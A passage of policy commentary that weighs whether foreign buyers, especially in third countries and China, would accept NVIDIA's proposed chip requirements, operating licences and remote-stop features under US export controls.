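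A better test would be whether customers in places such as Malaysia, Thailand or the Gulf states order less once NVIDIA enforces its new requirement. Nobody can measure that yet, because the company hasn't set a start date. Many customers will probably accept the requirement, since NVIDIA designs most of the best chips and the software also helps them find faults. Buyers largely ignored Intel On Demand when they could easily get a comparable processor elsewhere, but a neocloud that has built its business on NVIDIA's software can't switch so easily.

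Operating licences offer an honest owner much less, because they don't help find faults and they add another way for the data centre to stop working. A buyer might still accept them to get chips it otherwise couldn't. For example, a company in a country that the United States regards as a smuggling risk might prefer a licensed Blackwell chip to none, and the US government might allow the sale on those terms.

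The US government would most want a remote stop on chips going to China, because it trusts the buyers there least, but such a deal would also be harder to make there. China's government summoned NVIDIA merely on suspicion that the H20 had such a feature, and Chinese buyers can get Huawei's chips instead. Operating licences are therefore more likely to begin with buyers in third countries that want American chips badly and have no domestic supplier, provided Washington offers them something in return.
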